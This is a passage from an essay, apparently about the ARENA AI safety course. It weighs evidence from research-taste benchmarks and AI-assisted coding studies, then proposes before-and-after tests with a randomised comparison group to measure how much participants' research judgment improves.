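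Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' favourites might not have produced better research. Someone could do well by learning what people in the field currently like, so Nanda's warning about fads applies here too. The low initial agreement is also a problem for any course that aims to teach taste, because even experienced researchers often disagree about which idea is better.

### What coding practice is still worth

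The experts in TasteVal directed experiments for days without writing the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 both direct and code the experiments, and its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate coder. So someone who already has experimental judgment can apparently apply it while another programmer writes the code. But the human experts already had research experience, so their results don't show whether a newcomer could develop the same judgment without having written experiments.

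The Trio study gives a better reason to keep practising, because people with the assistant fell furthest behind in debugging. That is the skill a researcher needs when an AI has written an experiment that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing. A student who has masked the wrong positions in set 1.1 and found the mistake knows what to look for. Typing speed and memory for library functions matter much less than they did when ARENA began.

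Models also seem to be weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

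For now, this makes choosing problems a relatively more valuable skill for people, and it is the skill that ARENA's core exercises give them the least practice in. The skill may not keep that extra value for long, since the leading models' multipliers on TasteVal have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

### Testing participants before and after

ARENA could adapt these tests. A full TasteVal run takes too long and its problems are private, but a smaller version would fit into a day. Participants might get an unfamiliar behaviour in a small language model, a fixed AI coder and a limit of ten experiments, then predict what will happen when particular attention heads are removed. ARENA would need two problems of similar difficulty, with half the group starting on each. Participants couldn't improve their scores just by coding faster, so a gain would be better evidence of judgment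 than the ratings participants already give their own skills.

It would be even easier to show participants completed experiments without the results and ask them to predict the outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models this test on 1,173 experiments. ARENA could use records from past capstones, including failed ones.

TASTE is available to safety researchers on request, and ARENA could use half the pairs before the course and half after. With 46 pairs each time, one person's score could easily change by 20 points by chance. The average change across 27 participants would be accurate to within about 4 points, if their errors are independent. Scores might rise because participants' judgment had improved, or because they had learned which proposals safety researchers like over five weeks of lunches at LISA. Asking participants to explain their choices would help distinguish these two explanations.

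All three tests need a comparison group, since people may improve just by taking a test twice. ARENA could admit its 15 strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 30 for the other 15 places. All 30 would take the tests, whether or not they won a place. If the course improved scores by 0.5 standard deviations, ARENA would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which would take five cohorts. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the Trio study would take two.

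Someone would also have to check whether participants were following the rules on AI use. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. ARENA has everyone in one room, at least on the last day, which could make monitoring easier.
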